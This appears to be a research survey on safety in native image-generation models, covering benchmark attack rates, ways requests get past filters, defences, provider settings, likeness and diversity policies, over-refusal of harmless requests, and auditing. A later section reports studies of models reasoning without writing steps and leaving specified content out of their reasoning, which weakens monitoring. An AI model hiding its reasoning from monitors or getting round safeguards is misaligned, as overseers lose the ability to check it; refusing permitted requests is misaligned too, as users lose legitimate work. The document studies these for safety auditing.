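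But a score of 60% is weak evidence that a model can recognize its own unsafe outputs. If 60% of its outputs are unsafe and it labels every output unsafe, it scores 60% without distinguishing safe outputs from unsafe ones. Separate figures for missed harms and false alarms would be more informative. The low scores do fit the finding by Aerni and colleagues that a model can draw things it can't describe, and they suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on the generator alone to inspect its own pictures.

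### Are more capable models less safe?

Lee and colleagues argue that more capable models carry more risk because safety work has not kept up with ability. Across four open-weight models (Show-o, Janus-Pro, BAGEL and UniWorld-V1), they report a correlation of 0.53 between skill at drawing what a prompt asks for and attack success on image tasks, and 0.96 between scores on a test of multimodal understanding and attack success on text tasks.

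With only four models, unrelated scores would give a correlation at least as strong as 0.53 nearly half the time. The correlation also depends on which attack success rates are used. The rates for text-to-image requests alone give 0.53, but the image rates printed beside the skill scores in the study give about −0.28, which would mean that models with higher skill scores were slightly safer. The printed text rates give about 0.90 instead of 0.96.

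The study also compares Show-o with its successor, Show-o2. Attack success rose from 15.5% to 54.1% for written requests, but only from 60.6% to 65.8% for pictures. The researchers think the change of language model may be partly responsible, since Show-o2 uses Qwen2.5 in place of the much smaller Phi-1.5. The older model may also have been too weak to give a useful harmful answer. When the request was inside an image, none of Show-o's outputs was harmful, perhaps because the model couldn't read the request.

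Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 across their 11 generators between how closely the pictures followed the prompt and how usable they were for its harmful purpose. This is better evidence that a model's capability makes a successful attack more damaging. But capability doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds, since GPT-5 was among the most capable systems in UniSAFE and had the lowest attack success rate on plain requests for pictures.

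### Does reading the context help or hurt?

A word filter can miss a misspelled name or a harmless-sounding phrase that leads to a forbidden picture. A native model can interpret the whole request, the earlier conversation and any uploaded pictures together. In principle, it can distinguish a bloody stage prop from a wound, and detect that two innocent pictures would be harmful when combined.

The same ability creates new ways to get around safeguards. A model that understands two uploaded photographs and the relation between them can combine them well enough to cause harm, which an older generator that accepts only text can't do. Each part of such a request may pass a filter that checks it separately.

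Yang and colleagues tested whether deployed safeguards use the context. They paired each of 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, with the same nine editing instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three asked the system to blur or soften anything sensitive, and three asked in general terms for something harmful. Since the wording never changed, any difference in how the systems responded to safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures.

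| Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: safe / unsafe picture refused | gpt-image-1-mini: safe / unsafe picture refused |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.6% / 24.2% | 6.8% / 22.4% |
| Makes the picture safer | 11.2% / 20.2% | 7.2% / 20.5% |
| Harmful | 86.9% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 81.7% |

The picture made almost no difference when the words were harmful, but it made some when they were neutral. Both systems also refused about a fifth of requests to make an unsafe picture safer, contrary to the purpose of the rules.

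OpenAI's model refused one of the harmful instructions every time but accepted a second one 33% of the time, even though OpenAI's own moderation tool gave the two the same risk score. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words trigger the refusals.

Sexual content was the main exception. Across all nine instructions, OpenAI's model accepted 60.4% of edits to safe pictures in that category and 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. For hate, it accepted slightly more edits to unsafe pictures (68.1%) than to safe ones (65.9%). Filters for nudity have existed for much longer than filters for hateful imagery, and whether a picture is hateful often depends on what a symbol means in context.

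The test may overstate how often the safeguards failed, because it recorded whether the system returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful. A harmful instruction applied to a safe photograph might produce a harmless picture. People can also reasonably disagree about whether a service should refuse to brighten a violent news photograph, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

Context sometimes affected the response to harmful words. OpenAI's model refused about 82% of the harmful instructions on the benchmark's pictures, but only 68.5% on ordinary photographs unrelated to any risk.

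Open-weight models also rely on wording when they answer questions about pictures. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* reports that JanusFlow gave a safe answer to 50.5% of requests when both the text and the picture were harmful, but to only 19.3% when just the picture was. Harmful text presumably made the model safer because it had learned to refuse certain words.

OpenAI and Google have since replaced the systems in both UniSAFE and the editing test. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) tested a current system, OpenAI's gpt-image-2, and found that whether it refuses depends on a message's phrasing as well as its meaning.

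### Is the native design itself more resistant than diffusion?

The open-weight results suggest that architecture isn't the main reason some models resist attacks better than others. On plain requests for pictures in UniSAFE, the attack success rate was 64.1% for Janus-Pro, which is autoregressive, 65.8% for Show-o2, a hybrid, and 73.1% for Qwen-Image, which attaches a diffusion generator to a multimodal language model. These differences are small compared with the gap between any of the three and GPT-5, which had a rate of 26.4%.

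Diffusion systems with and without strong safeguards differ just as widely. In the OVERT benchmark, Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced harmful pictures more than twice as often as DALL·E 3's developer interface. OVERT and UniSAFE used different prompts, so GPT-5's 26.4% on UniSAFE can't be compared directly with DALL·E 3's 32.6% on OVERT. A fair comparison would run the same attacks on both models, with the same filters around them.

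### Which defences did researchers test in 2026?

One approach is to improve the filter that checks finished pictures. Zhu and colleagues' method of asking separate questions about each harmful function also works with a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It caught 49.8% of the harmful pictures when asked one general question. When asked the separate questions, it caught 80.4%, again without flagging any of the 200 harmless ones. A developer without access to a leading commercial model could therefore run a fairly capable filter, at least for the kinds of harm the questions cover.

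*SingGuard* (2026) trains dedicated filters on a balanced set of pictures as well as text. Its best version had an average F1 score of 0.914 across several image tests, compared with 0.857 for the best earlier open model. The study also shows that training on pictures matters. LlamaGuard3-Vision, an older filter with mostly text-based safety training, scored 0.0025 on pictures of weapons, missing practically all of them. Hateful memes were the hardest category for every filter, with no score above 0.87, because the filter has to read the words, interpret the picture and identify which group the combination attacks.

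A different defence changes the generator, so that an attack which gets past the filters has less to gain. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* edits the list of codes from which a native model builds its pictures. Inside the model, each code has a vector, a list of numbers that represents a small patch of image. The model draws pictures from a set of prompts, identifies the unsafe ones itself, and rewrites their prompts to be safe. The method then averages the differences between the vectors used for the harmful and the safe pictures, and finds the main directions in which they differ. It removes those directions from every code:

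W′ = W − λWP

W is the table of code vectors, P projects a vector onto the harmful directions, and λ sets how much to remove. For example, if the harmful direction is the first coordinate and λ is 1, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). This removal can also spoil harmless pictures, so a second step retrains the codes on safe examples, but only in directions unrelated to the harm. The two steps repeat until the results stop improving.

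The researchers tested the method on five native models and eight sets of harmful prompts. They report that several rounds removed more harm than a single round with the same amount of data. The method needs no human labels, so it depends on the model's ability to recognize its own unsafe pictures. The self-awareness scores in UniSAFE give reason to doubt that ability.

All three defences have results from fixed test sets, whereas an attacker can keep trying. If 1% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent, 50 attempts succeed at least once with a probability of

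1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a prompt that the filters recognize may never work, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 50 tries. A provider can look for repeated attempts across an account, as OpenAI does for biological misuse, and suspend the user before an attempt succeeds.

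## Who can set and adjust what the system will draw?

When an attack gets past a safeguard, or a safeguard blocks a harmless picture, someone has to change a rule or a setting. The company that runs the generator (the provider) can change almost everything, though filters are faster to change than trained behavior. Developers who build products on the generator can loosen or tighten some of the filters. Users mostly control only their own requests, and a request is hard to fix if they don't know what was wrong with it.

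### Filters change quickly, trained behavior slowly

A provider can add a name to a blocklist or move a classifier's threshold without changing the generator, so the change can reach every user within hours. The provider can also apply different rules to different groups of users. OpenAI has extra protections against self-harm and extremist imagery for users it believes to be under 18. Google considers a customer's settings and an allowlist when deciding whether to block pictures of children.

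Changing what a model has learned takes longer because the provider has to prepare new training examples, retrain the model, and check that its other behavior hasn't changed. OpenAI's safe completion method removes the written rules from the prompts before training, so staff have no rule text in the prompt to edit afterward. Adding standing instructions is faster because the model reads them with each conversation, but it may not follow them reliably.

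Trained behavior is better suited to rules that depend on context. For example, OpenAI allows hateful symbols in educational pictures but not in extremist propaganda. A symbol detector can't enforce that rule at any threshold, because the same symbol may appear in a museum poster and a recruitment poster.

However, context-dependent rules in filters are becoming easier to change. In September 2026, OpenAI described screening requests to Images 2.5 with "special-purpose safety prompts" and checks by a language model. If these prompts are written instructions, as the name suggests, OpenAI can edit a context-dependent rule almost as easily as a blocklist, though it would still need to test the new wording.

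### What can developers adjust?

The main image services let developers adjust some filters. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, describes a single setting with two options. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, which covers Nano Banana 2.1 and older image models, describes a separate threshold for each kind of harm. Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, offers a numbered scale.

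| Provider | What developers can set | What a blocked request returns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "auto" for standard filtering or "low" for less restrictive filtering | Sometimes the stage (input or output) and broad categories, such as harassment |
| Google | Thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content | The stage, with a rating for each category |
| Black Forest Labs | A tolerance from 0 (strictest) to 5 for FLUX.2, with a default of 2 | The stage and the categories |

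Google's settings are the most detailed. Its filters rate how likely content is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be, each on a four-step scale from negligible to high. A friendly insult, for instance, may rate high for probability of harassment but low for severity. The strictest setting blocks everything rated low or above, and the loosest active one blocks only what is rated high. Developers can also turn off blocking but keep the ratings to apply their own rules.

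Developers can't turn off some protections, including those against child exploitation and dangerous weapons. Graphic violence isn't one of the four adjustable categories either, although Google has error codes for it. Someone making a horror game might therefore be unable to adjust the threshold most useful to them.

Another Google setting controls who can appear in a picture. According to the *Vertex AI V1 API*, developers can allow everyone, adults only, or nobody. If they don't choose an option, the model determines whether people can appear.

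OpenAI's switch and Black Forest Labs' scale each apply to all adjustable content at once. A medical publisher that needs franker pictures of anatomy may therefore have to accept looser filtering of violence too. Neither company explains how much more each setting lets through. Black Forest Labs caps the scale differently for each generation, at 6 for FLUX.1, 5 for FLUX.2 and 4 for FLUX 3 video. A setting of 4 may not allow the same content in each product, so the falling caps suggest a gradual tightening but don't establish it.

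These controls don't require a native model. The FLUX image models are diffusion models, and Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* lists similar settings for Imagen, a separate diffusion model. The filters sit outside the generator, so developers can adjust them.

For the same reason, turning the filters off doesn't turn off a trained refusal. Google distinguishes the two in its documentation. A filter returns a block code, while a model that refuses usually writes a reply and finishes normally. In the Google forum thread *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, TKR_Josh complained that the model still refused requests with every adjustable filter off, sometimes after replying that it would draw the picture. The cause could be trained behavior or a filter that developers can't adjust.

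Developers can try to influence a model's trained behavior with instructions. Google recommends combining these with its filters, since a filter can only block an unwanted picture and can't change what the model draws. With OpenAI, developers can send a prompt straight to the image model, or they can instruct a chat model that handles the conversation and calls the image model as a tool.

The route may also affect which requests are blocked. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that the direct route blocked a request even on "low", while ChatGPT always accepted it. The developer suspected stricter filters, but ChatGPT may have reworded the request into something safer. One complaint isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

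### What can a user do when the system says no?

OpenAI's guide gives the example of a request for a poster that humiliates a coworker with insulting captions. Suppose the coworker is retiring and has asked for such a poster.

A system that silently rewrites prompts, as DALL·E 3's did, might draw a cheerful office scene. The user can't object to the change because they don't know their prompt was rewritten.

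A filter might return no picture. OpenAI gives developers "coarse debugging context" but withholds the classifier's scores, and it advises most of them to show users a generic message, though its sample code includes a few hints, such as a suggestion to remove abusive language. Vague messages make it harder for attackers, but also for honest users, to work out what triggered the block.

If the model refuses in words, the user can explain that the poster is for the retirement party. The model might then draw it or suggest a gentler roast. This gives the user the most influence of the three, but the model can't check whether the explanation is true, and a bully could give the same one. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, chat-model refusals also blocked many acceptable requests, so users may have to argue for pictures the rules already allow.

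Even if a user persuades the model to draw something, the request and the finished picture must still pass filters that the user can't argue with, and these may block it. A written refusal can also fail to explain the decision. One that TKR_Josh received said only that the system was a language model and couldn't help.

Users have growing control over the contents of an allowed picture. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) reports that people can now start from a sketch and mark where they want changes. These tools help users specify a picture but don't change which pictures the rules allow.

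### Public figures: from a ban to an opt-out

OpenAI tried to stop DALL·E 3 from drawing any public figure. In the trial of an early version, about 3,500 pictures, fewer than 2.6% of the total, showed one. After OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, 500 artificial prompts asking for public figures produced no pictures of them, compared with 2.5% of pictures from the early version.

A ban on depicting named people is simple to state, but it also blocks legitimate uses. One of OpenAI's test prompts was for an artistic picture of Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit, and the rewritten version described a respected elderly Black politician instead. Nobody could use the system to illustrate a biography or draw a political cartoon of a named person.

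In March 2025, OpenAI reversed the default and let GPT-4o draw adult public figures, subject to the same limits as edits of uploaded photographs. Public figures who objected could opt out. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors.

Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* why OpenAI chose an opt-out list over a ban on depicting public figures. A ban requires someone to decide who counts as a public figure, and Jang didn't want OpenAI to judge who was "important enough". An opt-out list leaves the choice to the person depicted.

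More broadly, she argued that caution has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. A company can readily imagine the worst use of a new ability, but not the jokes, lessons and artworks that its refusals prevent. She also thought that AI company employees shouldn't decide what people may create. Refusals can also send an unintended message. An earlier model's refusal to make someone in a picture look heavier or give them more Asian-looking eyes implied that these features were offensive.

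Jang also credited better technical tools. Without a monitor that can judge what a picture shows, a ban would have been easier to enforce.

The main objection is that an opt-out puts the work on the person depicted. An April 2025 commentary from the Australian university UTS (2025) described large numbers of pictures of public figures and noted that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to have known they could. Since some people may not know about the option, failing to opt out is weak evidence of consent.

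The policy also set different consent rules for editing a picture of someone and generating one from text. OpenAI prohibited users from editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent, but it did not require consent to generate a picture of a public figure from a text prompt unless that person had opted out.

OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, shows how an opt-out can fail. After it launched on September 30, 2025, users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI and his estate called "disrespectful depictions". Because dead people can't opt out themselves, OpenAI let their representatives opt out on their behalf. Fortune (2025) noted that it was unclear who counted as a public or historical figure under the policy, and whether families would have to apply case by case.

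According to Tom's Guide, the actor Bryan Cranston raised concerns after his likeness appeared in Sora 2 even though he was opted out. He later thanked OpenAI for its improvements. An opt-out list is easy to update, but it only works if the system recognizes the person every time.

By March 2026, OpenAI required Sora users who uploaded pictures of people to declare that those people had consented, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports. This declaration makes the user responsible but doesn't verify the consent.

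Some artists say the rules are still too strict. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, tong-118 asked the company to treat traditional fine art differently from photorealistic pictures of public figures, because a painting is less likely to deceive anyone. Google seems to make a similar distinction, since its celebrity filter looks for photorealistic depictions. This distinction addresses deception, but a humiliating cartoon can still harm the person it shows.

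### Why do living artists get a stricter rule?

OpenAI was more cautious about artists. GPT-4o launched with a rule to refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist, so these artists were protected without having to ask. OpenAI called this a conservative approach while it learned how creative people used the tool. It acknowledged "important questions and concerns within the creative community" but didn't specify them. One obvious concern is that a cheap imitation can compete with the artist's own work.

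Almost immediately after the launch, users turned their photographs into scenes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did the same with his profile picture. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* linked the end of the trend to the rule against imitating living artists, but noted that DALL·E 3's card had contained the same wording in 2023. A studio isn't a living artist, so it isn't clear that the rule covers its style.

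Users may also get around the rule by describing the style instead of naming the artist. OpenAI illustrated this in 2023 with two prompts for a cat "with abstract features and bright, bold colors", only one of which called it Picasso-inspired. A filter for finished pictures would have to judge how closely a picture resembles an artist's work, which is a much vaguer question than whether it shows a particular face.

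Picasso died in 1973, so a rule about living artists doesn't protect his style, but the instructions that ChatGPT apparently followed with DALL·E 3 did. They covered any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old. OpenAI could change that cutoff by editing one line, whereas a model that had learned the rule from examples might need training on new ones.

OpenAI's two 2026 cards for its image models don't mention artists' styles or the opt-out list, so they don't show whether the 2025 rules still apply. The rules on likeness may matter more now, because Axios found that the September 2026 model preserved people's likenesses much better than its predecessor did.

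### Who appears when the prompt doesn't specify?

During the DALL·E 3 trial, the people in generated images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI responded by changing the instructions ChatGPT used to rewrite prompts. If a prompt didn't specify race, age or gender, ChatGPT could add them, so that repeated requests for a veterinarian would show different kinds of people.

OpenAI compared several ways of rewriting prompts by scoring how well the rewritten prompts matched the company's goals. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

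| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a specially trained GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Revised for diversity | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The instructions were the easiest control to change and the weakest one OpenAI tested. Revising them alone raised the score by 3.2 points, about a fifth of the gain from the best combination. OpenAI still launched with only the revised instructions because a second rewrite would have made the system slower and more complex.

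Rewriting prompts has side effects because an added word can influence more than the person it describes. In one test, OpenAI asked for a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. Describing the guitarist as Asian tended to make the violinist Asian too, but describing him as African didn't have the same effect. OpenAI also warned that rewriting could carry its own biases.

Google had a much more public failure in February 2024. Its Gemini chatbot, which then used a separate diffusion model, Imagen 2, to draw pictures, produced racially diverse groups when users asked for German soldiers of the Second World War or the founding fathers of the United States. Within days, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, and it began restoring that ability about six months later.

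Google said that its tuning to show a range of people hadn't accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious, refusing some harmless prompts. Many observers blamed prompt rewriting, but "tuning" could also refer to training. Either method can go wrong if it introduces a rule such as "show a variety of people" without the exceptions.

Developers can also change the defaults through post-training. They train an existing model further on varied examples, such as doctors of different races, so that it produces more variety without awkward additions to the prompt. But developers can't read the resulting rule the way they can read an instruction, and correcting a mistake may require more training.

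### Did the native model have better defaults?

OpenAI's March 2025 comparison of DALL·E 3 with GPT-4o's native generator, which found slightly more women in the newer system's pictures, also covered race and skin tone. These are the results for pictures of one person, which automatic methods sorted by apparent sex, race and skin tone:

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
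| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people | 7% | 2% |
| People with light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

GPT-4o generally produced more variety, but the share of East Asian people fell, and neither system produced a measurable share of Southeast Asian people or people with very dark skin. In pictures of groups, the share of women rose from 35% to 44%.

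Even the modest rise in the share of women may overstate how much variety a user sees. OpenAI also measured variety with Shannon entropy, which for two sexes is

H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

Here p is the share of men and q the share of women. H is 0 if everyone is the same sex and 1 if the split is even. The overall shares for GPT-4o, 79% and 21%, would give about 0.74, but OpenAI reports 0.27. It presumably calculated H for each prompt separately and then averaged. Most of the variety would then be between prompts, for example if the system nearly always drew nurses as women and builders as men. This fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o drew only one sex in all 20 tries for 54% of the prompts.

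OpenAI also tested for the kind of error that had embarrassed Google, using prompts whose context implies what the people should look like, such as one for the founding fathers. The people in the pictures matched expectations 92% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97% with GPT-4o. The test excluded prompts that specified the people's appearance, because OpenAI wants the model to follow a user who asks for a historically inaccurate picture.

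A system can therefore vary people more when the prompt is open-ended and less when historical fact determines who should appear. But comparing DALL·E 3 with GPT-4o can't show whether post-training does this better than prompt rewriting, because the two systems also differed in their generators and training data. DALL·E 3's results already included rewriting for diversity, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether GPT-4o's prompts were rewritten. OpenAI described adding more diverse examples to post-training as work for the coming months, so that step can't explain the results.

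To isolate the method's effect, OpenAI would need to test one generator on the same prompts with only the extra post-training, with only rewriting, with both, and with neither.

A single figure for a model's "default" person also means little without the prompts used to produce it. DALL·E 3's pictures skewed female in the 2023 trial and heavily male in the 2025 test. The trial used whatever people asked for, while the test used prompts such as "a doctor", and OpenAI had changed its prompt rewriting in between.

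According to its reference pages, OpenAI has since withdrawn both generators from its developer service, DALL·E 3 in May 2026 and GPT Image 1 (the developer version of GPT-4o's generator) in October. The cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 contain no demographic results. Users can still override the defaults by describing the people they want. This is the only control in this area that requires neither a new filter nor more training.

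## What can providers and outsiders audit?

Fixing a safeguard requires evidence of what it did, and different people need different evidence. A user may want to know why a request failed, a regulator how often forbidden pictures get through, and a newspaper whether a picture spreading online came from an image generator. Separate filters generally leave better evidence about refusals and failure rates than trained behavior does, but the generator's design makes little difference to tracing a picture.

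### Why was a request refused?

A pipeline can easily produce records because each component passes something to the next. When DALL·E 3 ran on Azure, Microsoft returned the rewritten prompt and separate filter results for the prompt and the picture. A developer who got a strange picture could compare the original and rewritten prompts to check whether the rewriting had caused it. The revisions varied, so a developer who hadn't saved one couldn't reliably recover it. OpenAI's *Images*, a reference page for its developer service, still lists a field for the revised prompt, but the field is optional.

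Developers may also see only part of a pipeline's records. If a developer asks Google's Imagen for four pictures and the filters block two, Imagen returns only the other two by default. The developer has to turn on a setting to be told why the others were blocked. Google can return scores for subjects such as violence, but they don't fully explain a block. Google scores some subjects that it doesn't filter, such as health, keeps some of its filters' scores private, and returns no scores for blocked pictures.

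Some of Google's reason codes are more specific than others. Violence has one code for the prompt and another for the finished picture. But a single code covers "celebrity or child" in either place, so a developer who gets it can't tell which one the filter found, or where.

Native systems return different responses depending on what stopped the picture:

| What happened | OpenAI | Google's Gemini image models |
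|---|---|---|
| A filter blocked the prompt or an upload | A "moderation_blocked" error, sometimes with the stage and broad categories | A block reason for the prompt |
| A filter blocked the finished picture | The same error, sometimes with the stage and broad categories | A finish reason such as IMAGE_SAFETY |
| The model declined | A written reply without a call to the image tool | Usually a written reply, with the finish reason STOP |
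| Something else went wrong | Other error codes | NO_IMAGE, IMAGE_OTHER or, apparently, STOP |

The filter rows come from OpenAI's and Google's developer documentation. OpenAI can also report the stage as "unknown", which it describes as a rare fallback. The entry for a refusal by OpenAI's model applies only when a chat model handles the request, and follows from how that model calls the image tool.

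Refusals are the hardest to audit. Firebase's *FinishReason*, a reference page for Google's app-development platform, defines STOP as the code for a model that finished successfully. A program that counts only error codes would therefore miss refusals the model writes as text. Counting every STOP without a picture as a refusal would also be wrong. In *Complex prompt (possible cause) leading to no image with Nano Banana Pro*, a developer reported that a language-lesson app that often worked had returned STOP and no picture for a prompt describing people at a café table in Bavaria. That looks more like a malfunction than a refusal, but the code is the same for both.

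The auditor then has to read the reply, which may not reveal why the model refused. The stock sentences that TKR_Josh received gave no reason. Even a specific explanation is only generated text and may not match the actual cause. A better test is to change one detail of the request and run both versions many times. If the model refuses a poster of a named coworker but draws the same poster of an invented coworker, the name probably affects the decision.

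The reason for a filter's decision isn't always clear either. Outsiders can recompute any decision by Stable Diffusion's published checker, but they can't run OpenAI's monitor, which is itself a trained model. An error that reads "output, harassment" identifies the stage and the category, but not the part of the picture that caused the block.

Safe completion may leave no record of an intervention, since the user gets a picture and no error. With DALL·E 3, the rewritten prompt would show that "a political leader" had replaced Kim Jong-un. If a newer system makes such a change internally, an outsider can detect it only by comparing the picture with the request.

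### Does written reasoning explain the decision?

A provider could save any reasoning its models write, such as the reasoning from OpenAI's thinking mode or monitor, and review it after a complaint. Outsiders could review it only if the provider showed them the full text.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence. In an earlier study of language models, OpenAI found that reading it was far better for monitoring than reading only the model's actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor. Most leading reasoning models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

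But this evidence is becoming less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. According to the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

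One of the institute's tests measured how hard a math problem a model could solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

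In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

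None of these results comes from decisions about pictures. But deciding whether to draw a celebrity is presumably much easier than solving a 40-minute math problem, so a model may not need to write down its reasons. The provider learns something important if a plan to get around a rule appears in the reasoning, but much less if no such plan appears.

### What do the published failure rates leave out?

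A single refusal shows little about how often a system fails, so outsiders depend on the provider's tests or on their own. OpenAI's three cards for its image systems measure different things:

| | GPT-4o, March 2025 | Images 2.0, April 2026 | Images 2.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Yes | No | No |
| Recall of the prompt and image filters | No | Yes | No |
| Safety results by subject | Three subjects | No | Nine categories |
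| Same safety test on an older model | No | No | Yes |
| Significance tests | No | No | Yes |

Neither 2026 card has over-refusal figures to compare with those OpenAI published in 2025, so outsiders can't tell from the cards whether over-refusal has improved.

The missing figure also makes the safety results harder to judge, because even a filter that blocked every picture would get a perfect safety score. In April, 2,427 of the 3,112 instant-mode pictures followed the rules. OpenAI counted all of these as safe outputs, whether or not the filters would have blocked them. The published results would therefore be the same if the filters would have blocked 1% of these acceptable pictures (about 24) or 20% (about 485).

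The September card has a similar problem. OpenAI labels every blocked request "Unsafe Generation Blocked" and marks a higher number as better, even though the filters may have blocked some acceptable requests. It also marks a higher share of safe pictures as better. Since nearly every prompt ends in either a block or a safe picture, a model can hardly improve on one measure without getting worse on the other.

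Comparing leak rates across cards can mislead because the test prompts differ. On the September card's prompts, Images 2.0 had a leak rate of 1.64%, higher than Sunburst's 1.09%, though not significantly. The April card gave a rate of 0.87% for Images 2.0, and comparing that with Sunburst's September rate could make Sunburst, the newer model, look less safe.

The tests may differ in more than their prompts. In April, OpenAI generated a picture for every prompt and then checked which ones the filters would have caught. In September, it recorded whether the system blocked the request or showed a picture. The card doesn't specify whether the older model ran in instant or thinking mode, and OpenAI may have updated the filters between the tests. The change from 0.87% to 1.64% therefore doesn't establish a trend.

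Results for small categories need careful interpretation. Sunburst leaked no extremist pictures in the September test, but the card doesn't give the number of prompts. The percentages for that category are consistent with only 39 prompts. If that is the number, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Detecting a change in even the overall rates takes a large test. An auditor who uses separate prompts for each model needs about 7,000 prompts per model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall from 1.64% to 1.09%. Running the same prompts on both models, as OpenAI did, can reduce that number. An outside auditor could run the same set of prompts on every new release, including acceptable prompts that resemble violations, and have people check a sample of the results.

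### How can an auditor check two filters against each other?

The April figures allow an auditor to check whether the prompt and image filters miss the same pictures. If their mistakes are unrelated, the number of violations that both miss should be about

expected misses = V × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

V is the number of forbidden pictures, and r₁ and r₂ are the recall of the two filters. For instant mode, the formula gives 685 × 0.127 × 0.228, or about 20 missed pictures, and the filters actually missed 27. For thinking mode, it gives about 56, and they missed 58.

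The filters' mistakes therefore seem to overlap slightly in instant mode and hardly at all in thinking mode, which fits the prompt filter's nearly unchanged recall on pictures that the image filter missed. Even in instant mode, the evidence for overlap is weak, since chance alone would produce an overlap that large about one time in twenty.

A provider could use the same idea to estimate failures in ordinary traffic, where no grader has labeled every picture. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. With two filters, the estimate is

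total violations ≈ (caught by filter 1 × caught by filter 2) / caught by both

For instant mode, this is 598 × 529 / 469, or about 675, close to the 685 that OpenAI's grader found. For thinking mode, it is about 458, compared with 464.

The estimate is less accurate for the violations that matter most, which are the ones both filters miss. In instant mode, the two filters together caught 658 pictures, so the estimated total of 675 implies that they missed 17, but they actually missed 27. The method tends to underestimate the total when both filters miss the same pictures. False alarms raise the estimate, so people would need to check the flagged pictures.

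The provider would also have to generate images internally for a random sample of requests, including those the prompt filter flags, to test both filters on the same cases. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial system, because when the prompt filter blocks a request, the image filter has no image to check.

### Why is policy training harder to isolate?

OpenAI could test both filters on pictures it had already generated. Policy training can't be tested that way because it changes which pictures the model generates.

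Comparing instant and thinking mode doesn't isolate the effect of the safety training either. OpenAI credits safe completion for thinking mode's lower share of forbidden pictures, but thinking mode also reasons about the request and can search the web. Either might change the picture without safety training.

To isolate the effect of the training, OpenAI would need to compare two models that differed only in that training, using the same filters and prompts. It ran such a comparison for written answers when it introduced safe completion. A comparison for images would require training an extra model, and only OpenAI has the data and the original weights.

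The 2025 card reported results with and without the chat model's refusals. OpenAI could leave the refusals out because the chat model acts before the image tool starts. The comparison measures how many requests the chat model stops, but it can't show whether training changed the images the system then generated.

Outsiders can run a rough version of this test on OpenAI's developer service by sending the same prompts both directly to the image model and through a chat model. But the chat model may reword a prompt before passing it on, so a difference in results could come from the new wording instead of a refusal. Open-weight models allow a cleaner test. For example, Aerni and colleagues inserted Janus-Pro's start-of-image token themselves and found that the model could still draw what it had learned to refuse.

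### Where did a circulating picture come from?

A picture that has left the service usually carries no log of the request. Providers therefore mark the picture itself, in two main ways.

C2PA metadata is a signed record, stored inside an image file, of how the file was made. C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind the standard. The generator's software writes the record, adds a hash of the file's contents, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature and recompute the hash, which no longer matches if someone has altered the picture without updating the record.

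C2PA metadata is easily lost, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and many websites strip metadata from uploads. Its absence therefore doesn't show that a picture is a real photograph. A valid signature identifies who signed the metadata, but it can't establish that the scene took place.

Google DeepMind's SynthID adds an invisible watermark to an image. One neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels, and another learns to detect the pattern these changes form. Because the pattern is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot, cropping or compression. But it holds much less information than a metadata record, and checking for it requires access to a detector.

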